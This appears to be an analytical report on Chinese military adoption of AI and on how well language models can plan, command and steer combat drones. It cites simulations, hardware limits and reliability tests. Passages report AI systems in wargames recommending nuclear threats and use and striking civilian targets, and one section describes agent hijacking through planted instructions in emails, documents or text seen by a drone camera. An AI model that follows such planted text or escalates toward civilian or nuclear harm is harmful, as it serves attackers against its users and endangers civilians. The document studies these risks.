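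Reuters also examined about two dozen tenders and patents for putting AI into drones, IBTimes UK reports. These are counted separately from the DeepSeek documents, though readers could easily have confused the two. Taiwan News opened its article by stating that China was using DeepSeek to develop autonomous weapons, such as packs of robot dogs. The PLA issued its tender for robot dogs in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1. Reuters could not find out whether anyone had fulfilled the tender, the Taipei Times (2025) notes. The most visible example in the Reuters review was a military vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco promoted as a showcase for DeepSeek.

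Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not confirm this. The comparison is odd, because 48 hours would give the planners about 17 seconds per situation, hardly enough time to read a description of one. The system may well be fast, but speed on thousands of simple cases is little evidence that its plans are good.

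Politicians have also overstated the procurement evidence. The House Select Committee on China (2026), one of the two committees behind the November report, wrote to the commerce secretary in January that DeepSeek's systems "are now being integrated directly into military capabilities". The committee added no independent evidence to its source, Cheung and Lau, who describe adoption as "nascent" and report that some PLA experts doubt DeepSeek's usefulness.

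There is some evidence of actual use. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. China Technosphere reports that Tianji, a product for answering questions, planning and compiling intelligence, has a PLA-linked user. Neither case shows a model controlling a weapon. OODA Loop points out that the PLA keeps the extent of its deployments secret, so there could be more advanced uses that aren't publicly known.

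### The visits to Zhipu

The House committees reported one possible channel that doesn't involve tenders. They said people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu (now Z.ai) several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees identified the unit as the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, which they understand to be responsible for signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

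The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a line of contact with Zhipu. They did not say what the visitors discussed, according to IANS. The committees also produced a classified annex, so they may know more than they published, but outsiders can't judge the claim from the public version.

Anyone can download Zhipu's open-weight models, so the visits would matter most if the unit wanted something it couldn't download, such as early access, help with adapting a model or a version without safety limits. Z.ai also announced GLM-5.3 in August, and that model's hacking abilities would interest a cyber unit. The timing may be a coincidence, and the visitors may have come about something else. The unit's responsibilities suggest espionage and electronic warfare rather than drones.

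### Responses from companies and Beijing

DeepSeek, Norinco and China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions in 2025, and Alibaba declined to comment on military use of Qwen, according to DroneXL (2025). Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a company that publishes a model's weights may not know whether the PLA uses them.

OpenAI, the PLA and China's foreign ministry did not respond to the 2026 investigation. Anthropic told Reuters that it doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to firms that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. Moonshot AI denied building Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations. Beijing rejected the American accusations about distillation, accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and argued that American companies do similar things. Its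 response did not address whether the PLA uses distilled models.

McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, though they couldn't tell how many of the chips arrived. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, but at least some units were willing to take that risk. Many other requests required Chinese technology.

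In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) asked the Pentagon to add several Chinese developers of large models to its list of companies that support China's armed forces. The committee cited reports that Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg had already concluded that Alibaba and Baidu belonged on the list. A listed developer may lose American customers and investors, but listing would not remove a model that a contractor has already installed on a PLA network.

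## What can a language model do for a combat drone?

Researchers have used LLMs on drones mainly for tasks that can wait a second or more, such as turning an order into a plan, changing the plan, dividing work among several vehicles and describing camera images. Conventional software is still much better at keeping an aircraft stable, following a fast target and guiding a weapon to it. Nearly all the public evidence comes from simulators and small civilian drones, so it shows what military contractors could build but doesn't establish which systems armed forces have in service.

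### Turning an order into a flight

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes 1,037 trials of LLMs as drone commanders at the University of California, Irvine. The LLM ran on a laptop or in its developer's data centre and could call 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a point. Ordinary software checked each command before passing it to the drone's autopilot. Every trial began with one paragraph of plain English. Ramos Silva and Burke judged the result from flight records because the LLMs' own reports were often wrong.

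Eleven models from four American companies flew six routine missions in a simulator, such as flying a 60-metre square and landing. With one of the study's two autopilots, eight of the eleven succeeded in at least 90 per cent of their trials. A conventional script completed every mission it flew with that autopilot, faster than the models and with exact timing, so a unit that knows its task in advance has little reason to add an LLM.

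In another mission, the models had to look up the nearest hospital in a map service, without being given coordinates, then fly there and back. They succeeded in 37 of 51 trials. A script could do the same, but only if its programmer had anticipated the need to find a hospital.

The models were bad at timing. When the instructions asked for a hover of about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that. An LLM has no clock and can wait only by calling another function. Each turn took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds, depending on the model. If Ramos Silva and Burke had included the hover in the score, only one of the eleven models would have reached 90 per cent. They recommend leaving anything with a deadline to ordinary code.

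LLMs can also change a plan during a flight. In 27 of the routine trials, the checking software rejected at least one command, and the model still completed the mission in 22 of those trials. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) describes an LLM that manages a mixed team of robots. When a robot or a person reports a change, the LLM reconsiders the unfinished tasks, and it can give a task to a human if no robot can do it. Replanning could help the tank-hunting drone in the earlier example if the column had left the wood and nobody had written instructions for that case. But long missions are harder. Only three of the nine Irvine models managed to start, supervise and land a survey flight lasting more than ten minutes.

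### Dividing tasks among several drones

*MultiUAV-Plat* (2026) lists mathematical optimisation, negotiation between machines and reinforcement learning among the usual methods for dividing work among drones. Most of these methods need a precisely defined goal and information in a fixed format, whereas an LLM can start from a loosely worded order. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an LLM turned one sentence into a reconnaissance mission for several drones by writing the code that ran it. In 255 simulated missions using three different models, the drones found the incident they were looking for 95.7 per cent of the time.

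An LLM can fly several drones itself or give orders to other models that each fly one. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the South Korean company NAVER, compared the two arrangements using four simulated drones. All nine models that the team had not specially trained did better as commanders. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50 per cent of episodes when it flew all four drones, and in 93 per cent when it commanded four copies of a faster model.

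The arrangement let large models move the drones more often. A large model took about seven seconds to produce movements for all four drones, so the group moved only about eight times a minute, compared with 29 times a minute with a commander. Small models had often sent all four drones the same movement, and the arrangement prevented this by giving each drone its own model and camera image.

In the hardest task, the drones had to read numbers on three signs, add them up and enter the corridor marked with the total. As commanders, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in eight of ten attempts. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, succeeded once. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest Chinese model in the test, never succeeded. It is far smaller than China's best models, so its result is weak evidence about the gap between the countries. The results suggest that better general models make better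 commanders when the task requires reasoning.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested whether a team of drones needs a commander. In simulations at the Rochester Institute of Technology in New York, four drones defended an area for 40 seconds against two or four intruders, with LLMs directing both sides. In one team, a single LLM gave every order. In another, each defender's LLM chose a task independently. In the third, each defender's LLM influenced how much that defender bid for each task, and a conventional auction algorithm assigned the tasks. At least one intruder got through in 32 per cent of episodes against the team with a single commander, 29 per cent against the independent defenders and 15 per cent against the team with the auction.

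The auction prevented several defenders from chasing the same intruder. The commander's team rarely had this problem, but it almost never sent defenders to search for unseen intruders. All three teams used LLMs, so the comparison doesn't show whether the auction would have worked just as well with conventional bids.

Ullah and colleagues also gave the LLMs more control over the bids. With a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of episodes with a breach rose from 15 to 53 per cent. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol handled the extra control well, but it only matched what Flash-Lite had achieved with less control. Good conventional software around a model can therefore make up for some of the model's weaknesses, which makes a lead of a few months less valuable.

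### Commanding in simulated combat

*Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2025), from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Beihang University, used language models to command robot vehicles in simulated battles of five against five. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters described the arena from an overhead image, and another with 3 billion gave each vehicle an action and a destination. Conventional software planned the paths and drove the vehicles.

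| Team's decision-maker | Wins against a rule-based opponent | Wins against a reinforcement-learning opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 58% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67% | 56% |
| One vision-language model | 67% | 71% |
| Two Qwen models | 83% | 80% |

The two Qwen models had the best record, but against the reinforcement-learning opponent they did only 8 percentage points better than fixed rules. Wang and colleagues averaged ten experiments for each pairing, so a difference that small could be due to chance. The models also took about 15 seconds per decision, long enough for a vehicle at its top speed of 2 metres a second to cross the 30-metre arena.

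*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) tested an LLM in a combat game, where it chose which learned skill each team member should use. The LLM team won 67 per cent of its matches against a team that used reinforcement learning alone. A team that followed a hand-written decision tree won 72 per cent, but its performance was not statistically significantly different from the LLM team's. The LLM added coordination that reinforcement learning alone lacked, but a programmer who knew the game could write a script that did the same.

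Air combat leaves less time for an LLM to respond. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a simulator for air combat beyond visual range. Tan works at China's Air Force Engineering University. Programs learn to fight in the simulator by reinforcement learning, without an LLM, and make a decision every 0.4 seconds. An LLM that took two seconds to respond would miss several of those decisions. Reinforcement learning also suits the task because a computer can run a huge number of fights and score each one automatically. The simulator runs one-on-one combat at more than 100 times real speed.

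### Seeing, steering and guidance

Conventional image recognition usually looks for kinds of object on a fixed list, while a vision-language model can search for something a person describes in a sentence. In *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026), for example, the model had to find a partly collapsed building behind and to the left of a white clock monument. The researchers came from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several universities, including Northwestern Polytechnical and Beihang. Those two, like Harbin Engineering University, belong to a group of seven universities with ties to the defence industry. The project is civilian, and *OpenFlyV2* suggests inspecting disaster sites as a use.

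OpenFlyV2 marked the described object correctly in 64 per cent of test images, about the same as OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.5. Its estimates of the distance to objects were wrong by 47 metres on average, and GPT-5.5's by 53 metres. This accuracy may be good enough to report that vehicles are parked beside a factory, but not to aim at one of them.

Steering has to be much faster than any of this. In the Irvine experiment, the autopilot corrected the drone's position and tilt hundreds of times a second, while the fastest LLM took more than half a second to produce one command. Specialised AI can steer very well without using language. The AI pilot in *MonoRace* (2026) won drone races using a single camera. Its designers trained the controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for approaching the next gate and penalising it for losing sight of that gate. They also randomly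 varied the simulated drone's physical properties so the controller could cope with differences between the simulator and the real aircraft.

Even researchers who use LLMs to help aim weapons don't use them for guidance. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), an LLM divides simulated interceptors among several targets, but conventional guidance equations steer each interceptor.

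Vision-language-action models come closer to steering a drone. OpenFlyV2 produces 12 short-range waypoints at a time, ten times a second. Other software on the drone converts these into speed commands, and the flight controller keeps the aircraft stable. The model therefore sets the drone's path for the next few moments, while conventional software makes the fastest corrections.

Liu and colleagues flew their model, OpenFlyV2, on a commercial DJI drone in 300 trials at ten outdoor sites. Each instruction named one or two landmarks, such as a white building with tanks on the roof. The drone succeeded in 160 trials, or 53 per cent. Most failures occurred because the model chose the wrong landmark or turned too far. It did worst on university campuses, where buildings look alike. Military vehicles of the same type would look even more alike. The four navigation models they compared it with were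 too large for the drone's computer, so those flew only in simulation. In simulated flights in places none of the models had trained on, OpenFlyV2 succeeded 51 per cent of the time and the best of the four 37 per cent.

### How large a model can a drone carry?

The size of a model in memory depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

Memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

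*EdgeReasoning* (2025) describes Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a typical small computer for robots, as having 64 GB of memory and drawing 15 to 60 watts. A model with 8 billion parameters fits easily, since it needs only 4 GB when each parameter is stored in 4 bits, which saves space but somewhat reduces quality. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB, roughly eight times what the computer has, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would need 1,400 GB.

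Speed usually depends on memory too. To write each token, the computer has to read all the weights the model uses for that token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore gives this upper limit for a model serving one user:

Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Memory bandwidth is how much data the computer can read from memory in a second. *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026) lists 204.8 GB a second for the AGX Orin. The illustrative figures below round this to 200 GB a second and assume an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, about the speed of an airliner.

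| Model at 4 bits | Memory needed | Most tokens per second | Time to write a 100-token plan | Distance flown meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 50 | 2 seconds | 500 metres |
| 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion used per token | 500 GB | 12.5 | 8 seconds | 2 kilometres |
| 1 trillion parameters, all used | 500 GB | 0.4 | 250 seconds | 62.5 kilometres |

The middle row shows a common design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. The computer reads fewer parameters, so it generates text faster, but it still has to store all of them because the next token may need different ones. The last two rows are hypothetical for a small drone, because they require a computer with 500 GB of memory.

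Real computers are slower than the limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured two data-centre chips serving one user. The slower chip used 81 per cent of its memory bandwidth and the faster one only 27 per cent, so faster memory can improve speed less than its specification suggests. On a smaller Jetson computer, *BitNest* (2026) measured 7 to 8 tokens a second from 7-billion-parameter models stored at 8 bits, and up to 9.3 with a method for speeding them up. Even at 9.3, a 100-token plan would take about 11 seconds. The limit also excludes the time the model needs to process the image and the order before it starts writing.

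Reasoning makes the delay longer. If the 8-billion-parameter model in the table wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its plan, it would need 22 seconds, and the aircraft would travel 5.5 kilometres in that time. The chatbots that did best in the tests of the US–China gap might therefore lose part of their advantage on an aircraft.

During a delay, the autopilot continues with the previous plan, so the aircraft stays under control. A small drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover 30 metres in two seconds, which hardly matters when choosing a route to a distant wood but matters much more if the target is moving. In NAVER's tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash took 3.5 seconds per step and GPT-5 took 1.4. Gemini reached stationary targets that were visible from the start in 88 per cent of runs, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-5. When the target moved and began out of sight, GPT-5 succeeded in 65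 per cent of runs and Gemini in 48 per cent. Park and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference in speed.

Developers can reduce the delay by having the model write less. *LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an onboard model that gives a short movement command in about 51 milliseconds and takes about three times as long to describe the scene in a sentence. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would travel about 13 metres in those 51 milliseconds.

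Small general-purpose models are less useful for planning. At Irvine, three models with up to 8 billion parameters ran on a laptop, and none passed more than two of eight missions. Ramos Silva and Burke suspected that the long list of functions was confusing the models, so they tried shorter lists, but only one model improved noticeably. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), the best combination of small models completed 40 per cent of its missions.

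### Running the model on the ground

The survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) explains that drones' limited power and payload often force researchers to do the heavy computing on the ground. In *PAWN* (2026), a large DJI drone sent pictures over a mobile network to a server, which ran the model and returned movement commands. The drone had to get within 20 metres of its target in 200 outdoor tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 22, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-VL-32B in 18, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen in 10. The difference between GPT-5 and the larger Qwen could be due to chance. The researchers' own model, trained for flight, did better than all three. The drone's onboard computer did not cause the low scores, so access to a data centre is not enough to make a good chatbot fly a drone well.

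Offboard models can respond quickly. *Fly as Instructed* (2026) compared four models on a workstation chip. A 0.8-billion-parameter model took 92 milliseconds per decision, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model took 210. A 9.2-billion-parameter model took more than six seconds, mainly because it also generated a video of the predicted view. In *LocalNav* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find objects while running on a robot's onboard computer, but getting an answer from the cloud was still faster.

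While a drone waits for a new plan, it can stop or keep flying. According to *UAV-Flow++* (2026), stopping makes the flight jerky, but a drone that keeps flying may already have passed the plan's first points when the plan arrives. The researchers kept the drone moving and had it aim for a later point in the plan. *Think Like a Pilot* (2026) uses a slow reasoning model to advise a fast one that controls the drone's movements. The fast model was trained on deliberately outdated advice so that it would learn to cope with delays.

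When jamming cuts a drone off from an offboard model, what the drone does next depends on the instructions it has already received. The Irvine team's real drones landed automatically if they lost the link. In *SkySim* (2026), a simulated swarm holds its last commanded position if the LLM doesn't answer. Both are sensible in a laboratory, but over enemy territory either would probably lose the drone. A contractor could instead have a large LLM write the whole plan before launch, including what to do if contact fails, and load it onto the drone. The drone could then keep following the plan while jammed, although the LLM couldn't change it.

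If the enemy jams its communications, a drone with an onboard model can keep replanning, but it can't receive new orders or reports from other drones. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, a drone with or without an onboard model needs another way to work out where it is, such as comparing the ground below with a stored map.

Who decides also matters under jamming. When Ullah and colleagues limited the defenders' radio range, only 61 per cent of the commander's order changes arrived, and the share of episodes with a breach rose by 18 percentage points. The team with the auction was not significantly affected. But the researchers disrupted only the messages between defenders. Every defender could still use its LLM, which ran in a data centre that a real drone would have to reach by radio. The simulation also paused while the LLMs answered, which took about two seconds for the cheap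 model and almost six for GPT-6.1 Sol. To get the same benefit in a real battle, each drone would need an adequate model on board.

Large uncrewed aircraft have more computing options than small drones. A loyal wingman could carry a heavier computer with more power and cooling, and a nearby crewed fighter could carry another and communicate with the wingman over a short distance. A cheap attack drone has neither the space nor the budget for a heavier computer.

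### Frontier models that never fly

A frontier model can also improve a drone before it takes off, for example through distillation. LocalNav trained a 4-billion-parameter model on reasoning that large cloud models had written about finding objects. This raised its success rate by 9 percentage points, and further training by reinforcement learning brought it to 37 per cent. The large models still did better, but they couldn't have run on the robot.

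Large models can also produce training data. For OpenFlyV2, Liu and colleagues recorded about 72,000 flights through virtual cities and campuses. GPT-5 wrote instructions for these flights and questions and answers about the camera images. Two hundred people then checked this material and kept 60 per cent of it. The trained model flew real drones without being trained on any real flight data. A small Qwen model handled its language and vision, so OpenFlyV2 drew on both American and Chinese commercial AI.

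GPT-5 was more than a year old when *OpenFlyV2* appeared in October 2026. DeepSeek V4 had matched GPT-5's overall abilities in CAISI's tests by April, though those tests did not cover describing photographs. A Chinese model that trails the best American models by several months may be good enough for making training data, especially if people check what it writes.

Park and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model in a similar way. They used another AI model to label objects in public photographs that came with distance measurements, and simple rules to calculate how a drone should move towards each object. The small model's success rate in simulation rose from zero to 31 per cent. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 64 per cent in the same simulation, but the small model beat the frontier models on a real drone, where delays mattered more. However, the training made the small model worse at commanding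 four drones, and its success rate on that task fell from 33 to 3 per cent of episodes.

Language models can also help write a drone's software, so the drone can benefit from a large model without ever contacting one. *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026) used ChatGPT to generate pairs of spoken-style commands and matching programs, then trained a small model to translate between them. In *Efficient Onboard Vision-Language Inference in UAV-Enabled Low-Altitude Economy Networks via LLM-Enhanced Optimization* (2025), an LLM wrote and revised the reward formulas for training a drone system by reinforcement learning. *AURORA* (2026) describes software that lets an engineer request a simulated test of ground vehicles and drones in ordinary language, and an LLM writes the code for it.

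Ramos Silva and Burke also used AI to develop the Irvine system, writing the drone software with Anthropic's coding tools and directing AI agents that ran the test campaigns. They checked the agents' results against flight records and fixed faults in the safety code that a separate automated review had found. They do not report how much time the AI saved. Programming is only part of developing a combat drone, and a better coding model does much less to speed up flight tests or manufacturing.

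## Are the models reliable enough to direct weapons?

Language models are probably reliable enough to draft plans that someone checks, but not to choose targets on their own. Even the best ones sometimes give false answers confidently, and many recommend different actions when asked the same question twice. American models do better than Chinese ones on some tests of reliability, but this lead is much less consistent than their lead in general ability.

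### Why a high average score isn't enough

Suppose a mission has 50 steps, a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one error ruins the mission. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing all 50 steps is:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

A slightly more reliable model can be much better at long missions. On a mission of 50 steps, a model that is 98 per cent reliable at each step would complete about 36 per cent of missions. At 99 per cent per step it would complete about 61 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it would complete about 95 per cent.

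Real errors are rarely independent. A drone that is wrong about its position will probably get several later steps wrong too. But a model can sometimes recover from an error, as LLMs usually did in the Irvine trials after safety software rejected a command.

An average score also doesn't show which cases go wrong. If a model labels 9,900 of 10,000 test images correctly, it scores 99% whether its 100 errors are unrelated or are all ambulances labelled as armoured vehicles, but the second pattern is far more dangerous. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) contrasts ordinary benchmarks, which measure average competence, with tests that look for a model's worst decisions.

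Rare failures take a lot of testing to find. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens in fewer than one run in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 consecutive runs without one. Those runs would have to resemble combat, including an enemy trying to cause the failure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no existing method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

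### Confident false answers

The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions about subjects such as law, health and engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines a model's hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it did not get right, including those it declined to answer or answered only partly. A model that gave no wrong answers would therefore score zero, even if it declined to answer most of the questions.

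Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, at 8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79 per cent. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, is 67, so it must have got about 12 in every 100 questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21 it didn't answer correctly, which implies a hallucination rate above 50 per cent. Fable would be far more useful than the tiny model to an officer asking what defends a bridge, but when it didn't have the correct answer, it would be much more likely to give a false one.

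Chinese models do not consistently hallucinate more than American ones. Before a revision of the test in October 2026, the Chinese model MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the third-lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis had measured, at 25 per cent, behind two versions of the American model Grok at 17 and 22 per cent. But Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored higher overall than larger versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 because it guessed less often. How a developer trains a model to handle doubt seems to matter at least as much as how capable the model is.

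These questions don't test whether a model can tell a tank from a bus in a photograph, so the rates don't apply directly to a drone's camera.

### Instructions planted by an enemy

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working, and the model follows them instead of its user's. CAISI tested this in a simulated office by hiding attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the American closed models.

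This order matches the gap in capability, but the comparison was uneven. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' outer protections switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. Some of the American advantage may therefore come from filters around the models, which a PLA contractor could also build. The tailored attacks also covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

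Open weights create another problem for the PLA, because an enemy who discovers which model a Chinese system uses can download it and practise attacking it in private, as many times as necessary.

An attacker could plant instructions for a drone in a forged message or in writing visible to its camera. A vision-language model that can read the writing might follow the instructions, although CAISI's office test does not show how often that would happen. Conventional image recognition can mistake a decoy for a tank, but it cannot follow written instructions.

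### Judgement in simulated crises

The most direct comparison of American and Chinese models is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. The researchers asked four models from each country to advise governments in 151 nuclear policy scenarios, and put every question to each model five times. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and had five options, from not escalating to using nuclear weapons.

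The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Z.ai's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Less than 2 per cent of each model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons.

The models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem for a commander. The table covers the crisis questions.

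| Model | Country | Same answer all five times | Nuclear option in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 25% | 42% |

The American models were more consistent on average, but ERNIE was more consistent than three of them. Four models per country are too few to establish a national difference, and Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the results to country of origin. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often.

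Wording also affects how readily models escalate. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion, and their overall escalation rate rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent.

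*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a harsher test. Each model advised a fictional country in a game against an opponent that could not retaliate, and launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every condition. The three Claude models launched less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when its side was already winning easily, and never when the prompt was in Japanese.

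The instructions told the models to win and never mentioned casualties, so the rates were high partly because the models followed instructions. The effect of language is harder to dismiss. Neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues tested prompts in Chinese, which the PLA would presumably use.

Deadlines can also change a model's behaviour. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three American models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. But in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), war broke out in 65 per cent of ordinary games and in all 80 games in which the last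 round was known in advance. Game theorists would expect a known ending to undermine cooperation, so the models may have been following sound strategic logic.

Drinkall's simulations are closer to directing weapons because the models chose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all chose some civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.9. All three models are American, so models from the same country can differ greatly.

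An older comparison, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), also found that the most escalatory models were China's Qwen2 72B and the US's Llama 3.1 8B. These studies give little reason to expect that a Chinese model will show better judgement once it catches up on mathematics or coding. They also do not show that LLMs are worse than people, because most had no human participants. Payne describes one exception from 2024, in which LLMs were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

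### What the armed forces require

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before deployment (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), developers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again.

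Retesting would add to the time the Pentagon needs to put a better model into service, even if engineers could replace a drone's LLM in a day.

The rules also have gaps. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, even those that could attack without an operator's approval, such as the Altius. The rules also don't cover an LLM that recommends targets at a headquarters, because it is not a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the rules. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

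Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply the review. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked whether any weapon had passed it, the Pentagon repeatedly declined to answer. The update the White House ordered was due in early September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

Congress may write the review into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require a way for operators to intervene, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to choose nuclear targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check the weapons, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's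 budget by two-thirds.

Cheung and Lau found doubts about DeepSeek among PLA experts. The PLA also has little combat data for training or testing AI, because China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Exercises and simulations can fill part of the gap, but a simulated enemy does only what its programmers thought of. Jensen and colleagues note that China is one of seven nuclear-armed states that have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment doesn't cover conventional drones.

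### How far checks can contain the errors

If an LLM handles only five of a mission's 50 steps, and reliable conventional software handles the rest, the chance of success rises from 61 to 95 per cent. The improvement would be the same if the LLM handled all 50 steps and a human reviewed each one, catching nine errors in ten.

Conventional software can also block some mistakes. The safety check in *PEACE* stops a drone from leaving a permitted area, whatever the LLM orders. But the check can't distinguish a tank from a school bus inside that area, so it prevents navigation errors much better than targeting errors.

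Human review works less well if the model has to decide when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ greatly in how readily they hand a decision to a person, and that they misjudge their own accuracy. Larger models aren't necessarily better at this. Letting the models reason for longer and telling them how serious mistakes would be made their choices nearly optimal, but a drone approaching a target may not have time for the extra reasoning.

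Jamming can remove the human check. The original 2012 directive listed jamming and decoys among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. A jammed drone that needs further human input can't receive it, so under the American rules it has to break off the attack. An enemy could then stop attacks by jamming, which gives commanders a strong reason to let the drone continue without human input. In the 50-step example, losing the reviewer would cut the chance of success from 95 per cent back to 61.

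Speed also makes errors harder to catch. If the DeepSeek-based system from Xi'an is as fast as its developers reported, it produces more than 200 assessments a second, too many for any staff to check. Officers could instead review just the final plan, but they might miss an error in the assessments behind it. The PLA hopes planning software will help its weaker officers, but they are also less likely to notice a bad plan.

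The reliability required depends on what happens when the model fails. An army with thousands of cheap drones might accept a failure rate of 39 per cent of missions if the failed drones landed in a field. That rate would be much harder to accept if even a few of them attacked a bus or the army's own troops.

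## What can Chinese unmanned combat systems do now?

Chinese developers have shown groups of drones that take off from trucks, hold formation and divide tasks among themselves with one person in charge. They also claim that one such swarm picked its own target on a test range. Chinese troops already train with attack drones and robot dogs, but no public evidence shows these machines choosing what to attack. Among the best-documented systems, only the P60, a supply vehicle, is reportedly linked to an LLM, and nobody appears to have published a test of what the LLM does in it.

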